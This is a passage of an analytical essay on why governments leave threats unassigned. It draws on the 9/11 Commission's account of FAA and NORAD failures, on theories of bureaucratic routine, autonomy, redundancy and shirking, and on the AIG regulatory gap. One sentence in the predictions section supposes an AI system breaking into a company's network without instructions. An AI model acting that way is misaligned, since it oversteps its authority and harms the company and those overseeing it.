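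NORAD practised against aircraft used as weapons, but the aircraft in its exercises came from overseas and usually carried chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When the planners of the Korea exercise dropped the idea of a hijacked airliner, no other part of NORAD took it up. NORAD was also fighting to survive, because it had gone from 26 alert sites at the height of the Cold War to seven, and some people in the Pentagon wanted to close those too. Supporters of air defence argued that it was still needed against drug smugglers, terrorists and missiles, while NORAD saw cruise missiles as the main danger. The 9/11 Commission conceded that an expensive change of posture to defend against suicide hijackers "would have been a tough sell", but noted that NORAD never went through the available intelligence to try to make the case.

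After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, President Clinton asked Vice President Al Gore to lead a review of aviation security. The Gore Commission consulted experts inside and outside government, but its final report in 1997 did not mention suicide hijackings. The report concentrated on bombs, warned about surface-to-air missiles and criticised the lax screening of passengers. By 2001 the FAA's security staff were installing explosives detectors, as Congress had required, and were still finishing a rule on screening companies that the commission had endorsed four years earlier. With that backlog, the FAA was unlikely to take up a danger that the commission had left out.

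### The four-step method against surprise attack

The 9/11 Commission found that, for aircraft used as weapons, officials had taken none of the four steps that US analysts developed after Pearl Harbor. The first step was to imagine the attack. The Commission believed that if the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had done this from al Qaeda's side, it would soon have seen that the attackers' main difficulty was finding someone willing to die who could also fly a large jet. The second and third steps, identifying telltale signs and collecting intelligence on them, would then have covered attempts to buy flight training or advanced flight simulators. The fourth step was to set up defences, but neither the intelligence agencies nor the aviation security experts studied how to protect an aircraft from the inside or how to stop one that terrorists already controlled.

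This work belonged at the Center, which had taken over responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks from a separate intelligence officer for warning. Its analysts also used the method on al Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But most of its 30 to 40 analysts dealt with questions about collecting intelligence. George Tenet recognised in late 2000 that the Center lacked strategic analysis of al Qaeda. The Center set up a branch for this in July 2001 but struggled to find about ten analysts for it, and the branch's chief started work on 10 September.

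The Commission may be too confident that a study of al Qaeda's options would have led directly to the pilots. But once someone had taken the first step, the others would have followed fairly mechanically, and none was expensive until the fourth.

### Security at the airport and on board

The fourth step would have meant reviewing the FAA's existing defences, which the agency described as layers that backed each other up. The 9/11 Commission found serious flaws in every layer relevant to hijacking. The FAA's "no-fly" list contained 12 suspected terrorists, while a State Department watchlist had about 60,000 names. The FAA's longtime head of civil aviation security testified that he first heard of the State Department list at a public hearing in January 2004.

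According to the staff paper on aviation security, prescreening selected nine of the 19 hijackers. This had no effect on the plot, because selected passengers no longer had to have their hand luggage specially searched. The FAA had dropped that requirement when it computerised the system, mainly out of concern about discrimination and delays. Passengers could also take knives with blades under four inches through the checkpoint. The FAA had rejected a proposal to ban all knives in 1993, because small blades were hard to detect and the extra alarms would have lengthened queues.

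The last layer of security was the crew. The FAA-approved Common Strategy taught crews to accommodate hijackers, land the plane and leave the rest to the police or the military. It drew on scores of hijackings since the 1960s, which were more likely to end peacefully the longer they lasted. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 4*, the strategy "offered no defense" against the tactics of 11 September. Stronger cockpit doors would not have helped much while crews followed it. When officials proposed such doors in early 2001, the head of the security committee at the pilots' union said that he would open even a vault door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck.

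There were 33 armed federal air marshals, and they flew on domestic routes only on their way to an international flight. This practice also came from an earlier case, the hijacking of TWA Flight 847, which began in Athens and ended with passengers held prisoner in Beirut. In testimony, Garvey described the hijacking as a watershed, after which the government built up the marshal programme and gave it a mainly overseas mission.

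The 9/11 Commission thought that a serious review of the possibility of a suicide hijacking could have led the FAA to expand the no-fly list, search passengers selected by computer screening, put air marshals on domestic flights and retrain crews. All of these measures were within the FAA's existing responsibilities.

### The hijacking protocol

If hijackers did take over a plane, the FAA had to get help from NORAD. The two agencies had a written procedure for this, and the Pentagon's instruction on hijackings was dated 1 June 2001, only three months before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission described how a request was supposed to travel:

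1. The pilot tells an air traffic controller about the hijacking by radio, or sets the aircraft's transponder to the code 7500. A transponder is a device that transmits a plane's identity and altitude.
2. The controller tells a supervisor, and managers pass the report up through a regional office to FAA headquarters in Washington.
3. The hijack coordinator at headquarters, who is the head of the security office or a deputy, calls the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and asks for an escort aircraft.
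4. The command center seeks approval from the Office of the Secretary of Defense.
5. The order goes down NORAD's chain of command, from Colorado to a regional headquarters in Florida and then to one of three air defence sectors. All four planes on 11 September were in the Northeast sector, based in Rome, New York.
6. The sector sends up fighters, which follow the hijacked plane at a distance, report anything unusual and help with search and rescue if it crashes.

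The procedure did not provide for intercepting the plane, let alone shooting it down. It also rested on three assumptions. The first was that the plane would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear. The hijackers turned off the transponders on three of the four planes and changed the code on the fourth. Controllers could still look for a plane's raw radar echo, but it did not show the plane's identity or altitude. They did not usually display these echoes because they relied so heavily on transponders.

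The second assumption was that there would be time for the request to go up one chain of command and down another. There had been time in 1993, when controllers, FAA managers and the military last dealt with a hijacking together. That hijacking, in which a Lufthansa flight was diverted from Frankfurt to New York, lasted 11 hours and ended without injuries. On September 11, American Airlines Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center about 32 minutes after the hijackers took it over.

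The third assumption was that the hijackers would make demands that officials could negotiate. The hijackers encouraged this belief. On American 11 one of them said the plane was returning to the airport, and on United 93 the hijacker pilot, Ziad Jarrah, spoke of "our demands".

### The four flights

The table gives the times that the 9/11 Commission established from tapes, radar data and logs. The warning in the last column is the time between the military's first notice of a hijacking and the crash.

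| Flight | Likely takeover | When the FAA knew | When the military heard | Crash | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46, North Tower | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | 8:55 (suspected) | 9:03 | 9:03, South Tower | None |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | Feared by 9:21, but not recognised before the crash | 9:34 (only that it was missing) | 9:38, Pentagon | None |
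| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:32 by the controller, 9:34 at headquarters | 10:07 | 10:03, Pennsylvania | None |

The military had nine minutes' warning about American 11 because the FAA's Boston Center broke protocol. FAA headquarters learned of a possible hijacking at 8:32 and began to follow the procedure, but did not ask the Pentagon for an escort. Managers at Boston Center contacted the military themselves. They first tried an alert site in Atlantic City, not knowing that it had closed, and then reached NORAD's Northeast sector, where staff first asked whether this was an exercise. Major General Larry Arnold, who commanded NORAD's continental region, told the sector to launch fighters from Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod and "get authorities later". The fighters took off at 8:53, after American 11 had crashed, and had no target to fly to.

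A faster call would probably not have saved the North Tower. The Otis fighters took seven minutes to get airborne after the order, and they were 153 miles from New York. At the speed they later flew to Manhattan, they would have needed about 16 minutes more. Even if the sector had ordered them up at 8:25, when controllers realised what was happening, they would have arrived at about 8:48, after the tower was hit. This estimate is rough, and the pilots might have flown faster with a known target. They would then have been over the city when United 175 arrived, but their orders under the protocol would have been to follow it.

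When United 175 was hijacked, the FAA's managers were still occupied with the first hijacking. The controller responsible for United 175 was also searching for American 11, and did not notice for several minutes that United 175's transponder code had changed. A manager at the New York Center tried to report the second hijacking to the regional managers, but was told that they were discussing a hijacked plane and did not want to be disturbed. The military learned of the hijacking at about the time the plane crashed.

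American 77 disappeared from controllers' screens in Indianapolis at 8:56. The controller did not know about the events in New York and thought the plane had suffered a serious mechanical or electrical failure. The Indianapolis Center asked Air Force search and rescue to look for a wreck. FAA radar was still tracking the plane, but for more than eight minutes the software did not show the echo to controllers. When the echo reappeared, they were looking to the west and southwest, where the plane had been heading. American 77 flew east towards Washington undetected for 36 minutes.

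Meanwhile, at 9:21, Boston Center passed the Northeast sector a mistaken report from FAA headquarters that American 11, which had already crashed, was still in the air and heading for Washington. The sector launched fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia to intercept it, but because of a standard flight plan and a misunderstanding, they flew east over the ocean instead of north. The sector learned that American 77 was missing only because it had called the FAA's Washington Center to ask about American 11. When American 77 hit the Pentagon, the Langley fighters were about 150 miles away.

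Of the four hijackings, United 93 is the one where lack of time least excuses the failure to alert the military. At 9:32 the Cleveland controller heard a hijacker say there was a bomb on board, and FAA headquarters knew two minutes later. By then two planes had hit the World Trade Center. At about 9:36 Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base itself. The FAA's national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, replied that people much higher up had to make that decision and were working on it. Thirteen minutes later the Command Center asked headquarters about fighters. An official there did not know, and said that "everybody just left the room". At 9:53 two senior officials were discussing whether to request them. The plane crashed at 10:03, 29 minutes after headquarters had learned of the hijacking, and nobody at headquarters had asked the military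 for help or given it any information about the flight.

Boston had improvised an hour earlier under the same procedure, but Cleveland received an answer that sounded like the protocol and did not make the call. An air defence that works only if a regional manager ignores instructions is a poor one, so it is not enough to say that Cleveland should have called anyway.

The FAA acted much faster on matters it could settle alone. At 9:25, the Command Center ordered a stop to all departures nationwide while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. After the Pentagon crash, Ben Sliney, the Command Center's national operations manager, ordered every plane in the country to land at the nearest airport. No one had ever given such an order. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

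### The shootdown order

The FAA and the military had difficulty coordinating. The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up a conference call before 9:30, but until at least 10:00 none of the calls included the right people from both the FAA and the Defense Department. On the Pentagon's call, operators struggled with equipment and secure phone numbers, and the FAA did not join until 10:17. The FAA representative who joined had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to decision-makers.

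Vice President Dick Cheney reached the shelter under the White House shortly before 10:00. He and President Bush remembered a call in which the President approved shooting down hijacked planes. The 9/11 Commission found no document recording that call, though the records were incomplete. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney that a plane was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney gave it at once. The plane was United 93, which had already crashed, but the Secret Service was relying on its projected path.

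The order reached the Northeast sector at 10:31 in a chat message. The sector's commander did not pass it on because he was unsure of its implications, and two of his officers were unsure what the pilots would or should do with it. The pilots from Langley were told only to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and that he understood they had "already taken a couple of aircraft out", although the pilots had not fired at anything.

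Another group of pilots had much looser orders. The Secret Service had asked the District of Columbia Air National Guard for help, a request that bypassed the military chain of command. The Guard's fighters began taking off from Andrews Air Force Base at 10:38, and from 10:42 its pilots flew "weapons free", meaning that the lead pilot could decide to shoot. The Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters or the Pentagon's command center knew about these fighters that morning, and Bush and Cheney indicated that they had not known either.

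Clarke, whose exercise three years earlier had left this problem unresolved, was running the White House conference call. At 10:03 he reported that officials were asking the President for authority to shoot. Confirmation reached the call at 10:25, after others had sent the order through the Pentagon.

The Commission doubted NORAD officials' claim that they would have stopped United 93 before it reached Washington. The plane would probably have arrived between 10:13 and 10:23, which would have given NORAD between 6 and 16 minutes to find it, get an order to shoot it down, pass the order on and carry it out. At 10:10 the Langley pilots had explicit orders not to shoot. Nobody had told them why they were in the air, and when the lead pilot saw the Pentagon on fire, he suspected a Russian cruise missile.

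### Official accounts afterwards

NORAD's claim about United 93 depended on an incorrect account of events. In May 2003 its officials told the 9/11 Commission that the FAA had reported the hijacking of United 93 at 9:16 and that of American 77 at 9:24. They and others said the Langley fighters had taken off in response to one or both reports. By this account, the military had 47 minutes to deal with United 93 and 14 to deal with American 77.

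United 93 had not yet been hijacked at 9:16. The 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004) showed that the 9:24 notice concerned the phantom American 11, since the sector's log recorded that plane's tail number. Tapes from the sector and from FAA centres showed that the phantom flight also prompted the Langley launch, but neither agency had mentioned this in any public timeline.

The errors made people at the sector look slow, when they had received almost no notice. The errors also made the FAA look more helpful to the military than it had been, and drew attention away from whether the military could get accurate information for itself. For nearly three years, the public record described a system that had received its warnings and responded a little too late. Anyone trying to repair air defence from that record would have worked on speeding up the fighters' response, when the larger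 problem was that nobody had told the sector about three of the planes.

### Responsible but unprepared

The 9/11 Commission concluded that the FAA and NORAD had to improvise against an attack "they had never before encountered and had never trained to meet." It did not blame the controllers or the officers at the sector.

Specific agencies were responsible for dealing with hijackings before 9/11, whereas none was responsible for the danger behind the threat reports of summer 2001. Federal law required the FAA to protect passengers against "aircraft piracy", and the agreement between the United States and Canada gave NORAD "surveillance and control" of both countries' airspace. Because these responsibilities were already clear, a new law assigning the same task to the same agencies would have changed very little.

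Neither agency had the authority to shoot down an airliner or had planned to ask for it, so that decision fell between the FAA, the Pentagon and the President. To that extent, suicide hijacking was a threat with no owner. But the FAA could have handled knives, cockpit doors, crew training and a telephone call about United 93 differently under the powers it had. Its procedures were based on cases it had already seen, like those of investigators who expect to find a person behind every computer break-in. Clarke's exercise had shown the value of giving the responsible agencies an unfamiliar case, but someone then had to make them act on the result.

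## Theories of why agencies leave threats unassigned

For decades before the September 11 attacks, political scientists had been writing about agencies that keep to old procedures or turn down awkward new work. Their theories give reasons to expect the same behavior elsewhere, though the agencies of 2001 may just have been unlucky or badly run. Scholars disagree about whether it helps to have several agencies watching for the same danger.

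### Allison on standard routines

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison studied the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His "organizational process" model treats what a government does as the output of large organisations following routines. It is one of his alternatives to the common way of explaining such events, which treats each government as a single person choosing the best way to reach a goal.

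In this model, a government divides a problem among different organisations. Each organisation interprets its part according to its own priorities and responds with a procedure it has already rehearsed. If no procedure fits, its staff look for a new one similar to an existing one. Leaders can choose which procedure to trigger, but they can rarely get a new one at short notice. An organisation's current behaviour is therefore the best guide to what it will do next.

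The Soviet crews in Cuba, for example, laid out the missile sites much as they would have at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. On 4 October, officials in Washington approved a spy flight over western Cuba, but no plane photographed the missiles until 14 October. Allison blamed much of the delay on an argument between the CIA and the Air Force over who should fly, which ended with Air Force pilots flying CIA planes. Bad weather also contributed to the delay.

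If Allison is right, a threat can go unassigned even though nobody has refused it. Staff handle each report through the existing routine that seems to fit it best, as the CIA did when it left Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's case with a branch that tracked fugitives. Nobody handles the parts of the threat that fit no familiar routine.

Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond objected in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that simple routines can combine to produce quite sophisticated behaviour. The FAA's unprecedented order to land every plane on 11 September supports their point, because controllers and pilots already knew how to land each one. Routines are a bigger handicap when the response includes a step that nobody has practised, such as getting permission to shoot down an airliner.

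### Wilson on autonomy

James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies often care more about autonomy than about the extra work, staff and money they are commonly assumed to want. By autonomy he meant fairly undisputed control over a distinct job. An agency with few rivals and a clear job can give its staff a shared sense of mission. New tasks may bring in money but blur that mission.

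Wilson drew up rules that an agency head would follow to protect the agency's autonomy. The head should look for tasks that no one else is doing and fight any organisation that tries to take over the agency's own tasks. But they should avoid tasks that differ much from the agency's central work, be wary of joint ventures, and stay away from anything likely to divide or anger the groups the agency depends on. They should also avoid "learned vulnerabilities", the kinds of mistake that have got the agency into trouble before. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until 1972, followed several of these rules when he kept the Bureau out of drug enforcement, partly because he feared that dealers would bribe his agents.

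Under Wilson's theory, an agency looking for work that no one else does might welcome responsibility for an unclaimed threat. But it will want the parts that resemble its existing work, and leave the parts that require partners, upset its supporters or remind people of an old scandal. Before 2001, a broad search for terrorists inside the country had all of these drawbacks for the FBI.

The theory can explain both why an agency claims a task and why it refuses one. Testing it would therefore require identifying an agency's central work in advance, perhaps by looking at what the agency promotes people for.

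### Zegart on the failure to adapt

Allison and Wilson offered general theories. In *Spying Blind* (2007), Amy Zegart asked why the CIA and the FBI had changed so little after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. She acknowledged that both had started new counterterrorism programmes in the 1990s, but argued that they did not adapt as fast or as fully as they could have, even though their leaders knew about the danger from al Qaeda.

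The first of Zegart's three causes is the nature of organisations. Officials have limited time and information, specialisation makes it hard for offices to see each other's work, and habits become harder to change with age. Businesses have these problems too, but a business that doesn't adapt may close. Of 5.5 million American firms that the Census Bureau tracked in 1990, 31 percent no longer existed four years later. By contrast, Herbert Kaufman found that 85 percent of the government agencies he sampled from 1923 still existed fifty years later.

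The second cause is self-interest. Reforms such as changing the CIA's personnel system win presidents and members of Congress few votes, and officials in other agencies resist anything that reduces their authority. The third is the fragmented structure of the federal government, which gives opponents many chances to block or weaken a reform. In 1947 the existing intelligence services in the FBI, the State Department and the armed forces stripped the new CIA of any strong powers over them.

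Congress also had a gap in its oversight before 2001. Members of the judiciary committees thought the intelligence committees were responsible for overseeing the FBI's intelligence work, and neither set of committees properly oversaw the Bureau's counterterrorism programme.

To avoid judging the agencies by hindsight, Zegart looked at recommendations made before the attacks. She collected them from twelve unclassified studies of US intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001, including reports by national commissions and think tanks and the FBI's own strategic plan. She excluded recommendations that proposed no concrete step, focused narrowly on saving money or had an outcome she could not establish. That left 514, of which 340 concerned the intelligence agencies. She used at least two sources to check whether each had been carried out, and when the sources disagreed she took the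 more generous answer.

| Outcome before 11 September 2001 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 35 | 10% |
| Partly carried out | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

In the book, Zegart wrote that the 35 successes included several minor recommendations to keep studying a problem. In a blog post, *9/11* (2007), she described most of the 35 that way. About 84 percent of the 340 recommendations concerned personnel and information sharing, coordination between agencies, setting priorities, or the use of human spies. The official inquiries after the attacks criticised the agencies for weaknesses in the same areas.

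This is good evidence that people in Washington knew about the problems in advance, but it does not show that carrying out the recommendations would have exposed the plot. The count gives minor and major changes the same weight, and the FBI's strategic plan alone supplied 54 of the 340. The advice was also not always consistent. Nine of the studies recommended more aggressive human spying and one recommended less. There is also no comparison figure, and since governments ignore a lot of advice from commissions, 79 percent may not be unusual.

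Zegart also counted 23 opportunities to penetrate and possibly disrupt the plot, eleven for the CIA and twelve for the FBI. The agencies missed all of them. She wrote that a record as poor as the CIA's "suggests something more fundamental is broken."

That inference is weaker than it seems. Eight of the CIA's eleven opportunities concern the same two hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, and the FBI's twelve include the Phoenix memo on flight schools more than once. Zegart also worked backwards from a plot that had succeeded, as the 9/11 Commission had done when it listed ten missed opportunities. If the CIA had stopped Mihdhar at the first opportunity, there might have been no later ones to count.

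Zegart's argument about leadership is stronger. Clinton's advisers met daily during the alert of December 1999, and some of them believed the meetings had prevented attacks. But the customs inspector who caught Ahmed Ressam that month had not been put on heightened alert, and she credited her training and experience. After the September 11 attacks, FBI Director Robert Mueller had political support and a sense of urgency, but by 2005 the Bureau had spent $170 million on an electronic case file system that did not work. These are only two cases, but they count against Richard Posner's view that the sensible remedy in 2001 was to change the managers.

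Responsible Statecraft (2021) defended the CIA, arguing that it had reformed itself without outside pressure by bringing officers from different parts of the agency into one counterterrorism centre and then setting up a unit on bin Laden. By early 2001 the intelligence agencies publicly ranked his group as the country's most serious security threat. The article called this a strategic success and the attacks a tactical failure. Joshua Rovner and Austin Long also challenged Zegart in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), a published exchange in which they called the failure to adapt only "apparent". The defence is fair on general warning, but the agencies could rank al Qaeda first and still have nobody responsible for looking for its members inside the United States, which is more than a tactical failure.

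### Landau's case for overlap

Since any one agency may neglect a threat, governments can assign it to several as a precaution. Reformers usually dislike such overlap because it looks wasteful, but Martin Landau defended it in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He began with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and told Landau that all planes had such safety factors built in. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and thought this redundancy explained both its reliability and its adaptability.

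He thought that government needed spare parts too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes him as writing that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. If a single office watches for a danger and reports that all is well, nobody else has the information to contradict it.

The arithmetic strongly favours Landau. Suppose that each agency catches a threat with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then *n* agencies all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If four agencies each have a 50% chance of catching a threat, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5^4, or about 6%. A single agency would have to catch about 94% of threats to do as well. With enough agencies, the system can be as reliable as anyone likes, even if each agency is mediocre.

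But the result holds only if failures are independent, and even in aircraft they sometimes are not. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems, leaving the crew with almost no control. Agencies can also fail together if they share sources or assumptions, such as the belief in 2001 that al Qaeda would strike overseas. Suppose a shared assumption blinds all four agencies to one threat in five, while each still catches half of all threats and their other misses are independent. About 22% of threats will then get past all four, instead of 6%. Adding more agencies cannot bring that figure below 20%.

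Overlap also produces more false alarms. If each of the four agencies independently raises a false alarm on 5% of quiet days, at least one will do so on about 19% of those days.

### Sagan's reply

After September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less safe, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. An extra guard, for example, is one more person who might help a thief. The second is "social shirking", in which people do less because they think others are keeping watch. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation takes more risks because it feels safer.

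Social shirking can reverse Landau's result. If each of the same four agencies relaxes because the other three are on duty, and so catches a threat only 15% of the time instead of 50%, the probability that all four miss it is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. One diligent agency would miss it only 50% of the time. The four do worse than one only if each agency's detection rate falls below about 16%, a loss of more than two-thirds of its effectiveness.

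An experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), tested how much people relax when they think others could act. Students heard over an intercom what they thought was another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. If five people each independently had a 31% chance of acting, all five would fail to act about 16% of the time, compared with 15% for one person alone. Relaxing that much cancels the benefit of having more people, but leaves the group only slightly less likely to act than one person alone. Agencies with paid staff and written duties might relax less than students in a laboratory, though their inaction can last for years.

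Matthew Bunn replied to Sagan in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, reporting some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, of effects that could undermine extra security at some American nuclear plants. But he pointed out that Sagan's arguments showed only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses: common-mode error could make the system backfire, and shirking wasted effort and made common-mode error worse. On a Stanford panel transcribed in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan described his exchange with Bunn as fairly theoretical and said that they had both recognised a lack of good empirical work on insider threats.

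### The volunteer's dilemma

Sagan explained why people might relax, but the 15% figure was only an assumption. The volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, shows how far agencies would relax if each weighed its own gains and losses.

In one model, several agencies face the same threat, and any one of them can deal with it alone. If any agency acts, every agency gets a benefit *b*, but an agency that acts also loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. The agencies choose at the same time, without consulting one another. Each would rather act than leave the threat unanswered, but would prefer that another agency act.

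Suppose that there are *n* identical agencies and that each stays out with probability *q*. An agency that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. An agency that stays out gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 all stay out too, so on average it gets *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). In equilibrium the two must be equal, because otherwise every agency would prefer one of them. This gives:

*q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

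The chance that nobody acts is the chance that all *n* stay out:

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

If acting costs a quarter of what it is worth, so that *c*/*b* = 0.25, the results are:

| Agencies | Chance that a given agency acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 4 | 37% | 16% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

Adding an agency always makes it more likely that nobody acts, even though every agency can see the threat and thinks it is worth dealing with. As the number of agencies grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 25%.

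Laboratory results only partly agree with the theory. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found that people in larger groups volunteered less often, as the theory predicts. But they volunteered more often than it predicts, so the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups got bigger.

The game has other equilibria, in which one agency always deals with the threat and the others never do. Identical agencies that cannot talk to each other have no way to settle which one will act, but a president or a legislature can name one. This is the simplest argument for assigning a threat to one agency. But the public receives most of the benefit of preventing an attack, while the named agency risks scandal and loses time for other work. If that agency would lose more than it gains by acting, it will neglect the task unless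 its superiors reward it for doing the work or punish it for not doing so.

Real agencies depart from these assumptions in other ways:

- They differ in skill and legal power, so the agency that notices a threat may not be able to stop it.
- One volunteer is often not enough. On 11 September the FAA could find a hijacked plane but needed the military to intercept it.
- They can talk to each other, and they deal with each other for years, so one that never does its share may pay for it later.
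- They sometimes compete for credit, as the CIA and the Air Force did over Cuba, which makes them work harder or get in each other's way.
- They may not recognise the threat at all. In the game, everyone knows that there is something to be done.

Landau's calculation makes a different simplification by treating each agency's effort as fixed. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) criticised earlier work on overlap for making the same assumption, and offered a model in which agencies choose their own effort and may want different policies from the politicians above them. The calculations above cannot determine how many agencies a real threat needs, but they show that the number depends on how each agency reacts to the others, which is not visible on an organisation chart.

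### Predictions for a new threat

These theories are useful here only if they apply to a threat that has not yet been dealt with and if evidence could prove them wrong.

| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Allison: routines | Agencies treat the threat as the nearest thing they already handle | An agency designs and rehearses a new response before the first serious incident |
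| Wilson: autonomy | Agencies claim the parts that resemble their central work and avoid shared or unpopular ones | An agency volunteers for a part that needs partners and annoys its supporters |
| Zegart: adaptation | Experts identify the problem early, but most important reforms stall | Agencies make most of the important changes within a few years, without a disaster |
| Landau: redundancy | Several independent agencies miss the threat less often than one | Threats with several watchers go unnoticed as often as threats with one |
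| Sagan and Diekmann: shirking | Each agency does less as more agencies share the task | Agencies work as hard, or harder, when others have the same task |

If an AI system broke into a company's network without instructions from anyone, Allison's theory suggests the FBI would start by looking for a human hacker. Wilson's suggests agencies would compete to investigate the break-in but be less eager to take responsibility for deciding whether the company could run the system again. Landau would want several agencies watching, and Sagan would ask whether each was relying on the others. More than one of these theories could be right, because a government can have too many agencies detecting a threat and none with the authority to decide what to do about it.

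Zegart tested her theory against the years after 2001, which she considered a hard case because the worst terrorist attack in American history should have produced reform if anything could. In 2007 she judged that the worst deficiencies remained. More has changed since. The Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again* describes the changes in the twenty years after the attack as the largest restructuring of American intelligence since 1947, and credits the agencies with great successes against terrorism. It argues that they must quickly adapt again, this time to technologies including artificial intelligence. Agencies can evidently change a great deal after a disaster, but it remains unclear whether they can do so before one.

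Scholars, though, have mostly fitted these theories to failures and crises they already knew about. Zegart first planned to compare agencies that adapted well to the end of the Cold War with agencies that adapted badly, but officials told her that none had done particularly well, so she had no successes to compare with the failures. Old routines, jealously guarded missions and overlapping duties are common in government, including in agencies that coped with new threats, so finding them in an agency that failed does not prove that they caused the failure. A fairer test would also include threats that the government handled well.

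## Comparison cases: AIG, small drones and the Year 2000 bug

Old routines and overlapping duties are common across government, so finding them in a second disaster would not settle whether they caused the failures of 2001. The three cases compared here therefore include a threat that the government dealt with in time, the Year 2000 bug.

The near-collapse of the insurer AIG in 2008 was a clear failure. The small drones that flew over military bases and New Jersey in 2023 and 2024 did little damage, but officials struggled to say whose they were or who could stop them. The Year 2000 computer bug passed with little disruption and is the closest of the three to a success.

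### AIG and the thrift regulator

American International Group (AIG) had over $1 trillion in assets and 76 million customers. One of its subsidiaries, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps from London. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a borrower or a security defaults. AIG had also agreed to hand over cash as collateral if the securities lost value or its own credit rating fell, so it could run out of money long before anyone defaulted. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), 125 of the subsidiary's roughly 44,000 contracts caused its losses. Most of the losses came from swaps on bundles of mortgage-related debt.

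A swap of this kind works much like insurance, but no insurance regulator supervised it. The states regulate insurance in the United States, and Financial Products was not one of the AIG companies they oversaw. A swap is also a traded financial contract, so federal securities or commodities regulators might have stepped in, but the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 exempted credit default swaps from both sets of rules. The act also kept the states from regulating them, as *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, explains. The commission argued that if the states had been able to treat swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to hold reserves against them and could not have sold them to speculators.

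AIG as a whole did have a supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a bureau of the Treasury Department. OTS supervised any company that owned a savings bank, or thrift, and AIG owned a small one that held 0.14% of its assets. The Congressional Oversight Panel found that OTS was the only regulator with explicit authority to look at all of AIG, and the only one with any authority over Financial Products. But the law required OTS to supervise the parent company for the sake of the thrift. OTS could restrict AIG's other activities if it had reason to think they seriously endangered the thrift, and the thrift looked healthy.

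OTS had also persuaded European regulators to rely on it. European rules required a foreign financial group to have a home-country regulator that supervised the whole group. In January 2007 the French banking regulator accepted OTS in that role, which exempted Financial Products from most British and European oversight. The decision gave OTS no new powers. John Reich, a former OTS director, later told the inquiry that he had not understood his agency's responsibilities under the European rules.

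After the collapse, many officials believed that no one had regulated AIG's swaps. Donald Kohn of the Federal Reserve told a Senate Banking Committee hearing in March 2009 that Financial Products and its activities "are not regulated" (*American International Group*, 2009). Scott Polakoff, the acting director of OTS, then volunteered that his agency had "some responsibility and accountability here". When Senator Mel Martinez replied that the senators had assumed there was no such regulator, Polakoff said, "I'm the one," according to NPR's *Regulating AIG*.

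His agency's record was poor. In July 2007 OTS did a limited review of the swaps and concluded that the risk was too small to measure. A week later the bank Goldman Sachs sent AIG its first demand for collateral. In February 2008 AIG announced $11.1 billion in losses on the swaps. OTS lowered its rating of the company in March and wrote to AIG about its risk management, but did not begin an in-depth review until September, days before the rescue. It finished the review more than a month after AIG failed.

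Polakoff later said that OTS should have told AIG to stop selling the swaps before December 2005. C.K. Lee, who ran the OTS team responsible for AIG, told ProPublica (*Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?*) that his staff had regarded the swaps as "fairly benign products" and had missed the effect of the collateral terms. Reich said that for OTS to claim total responsibility for AIG was "like a gnat on an elephant".

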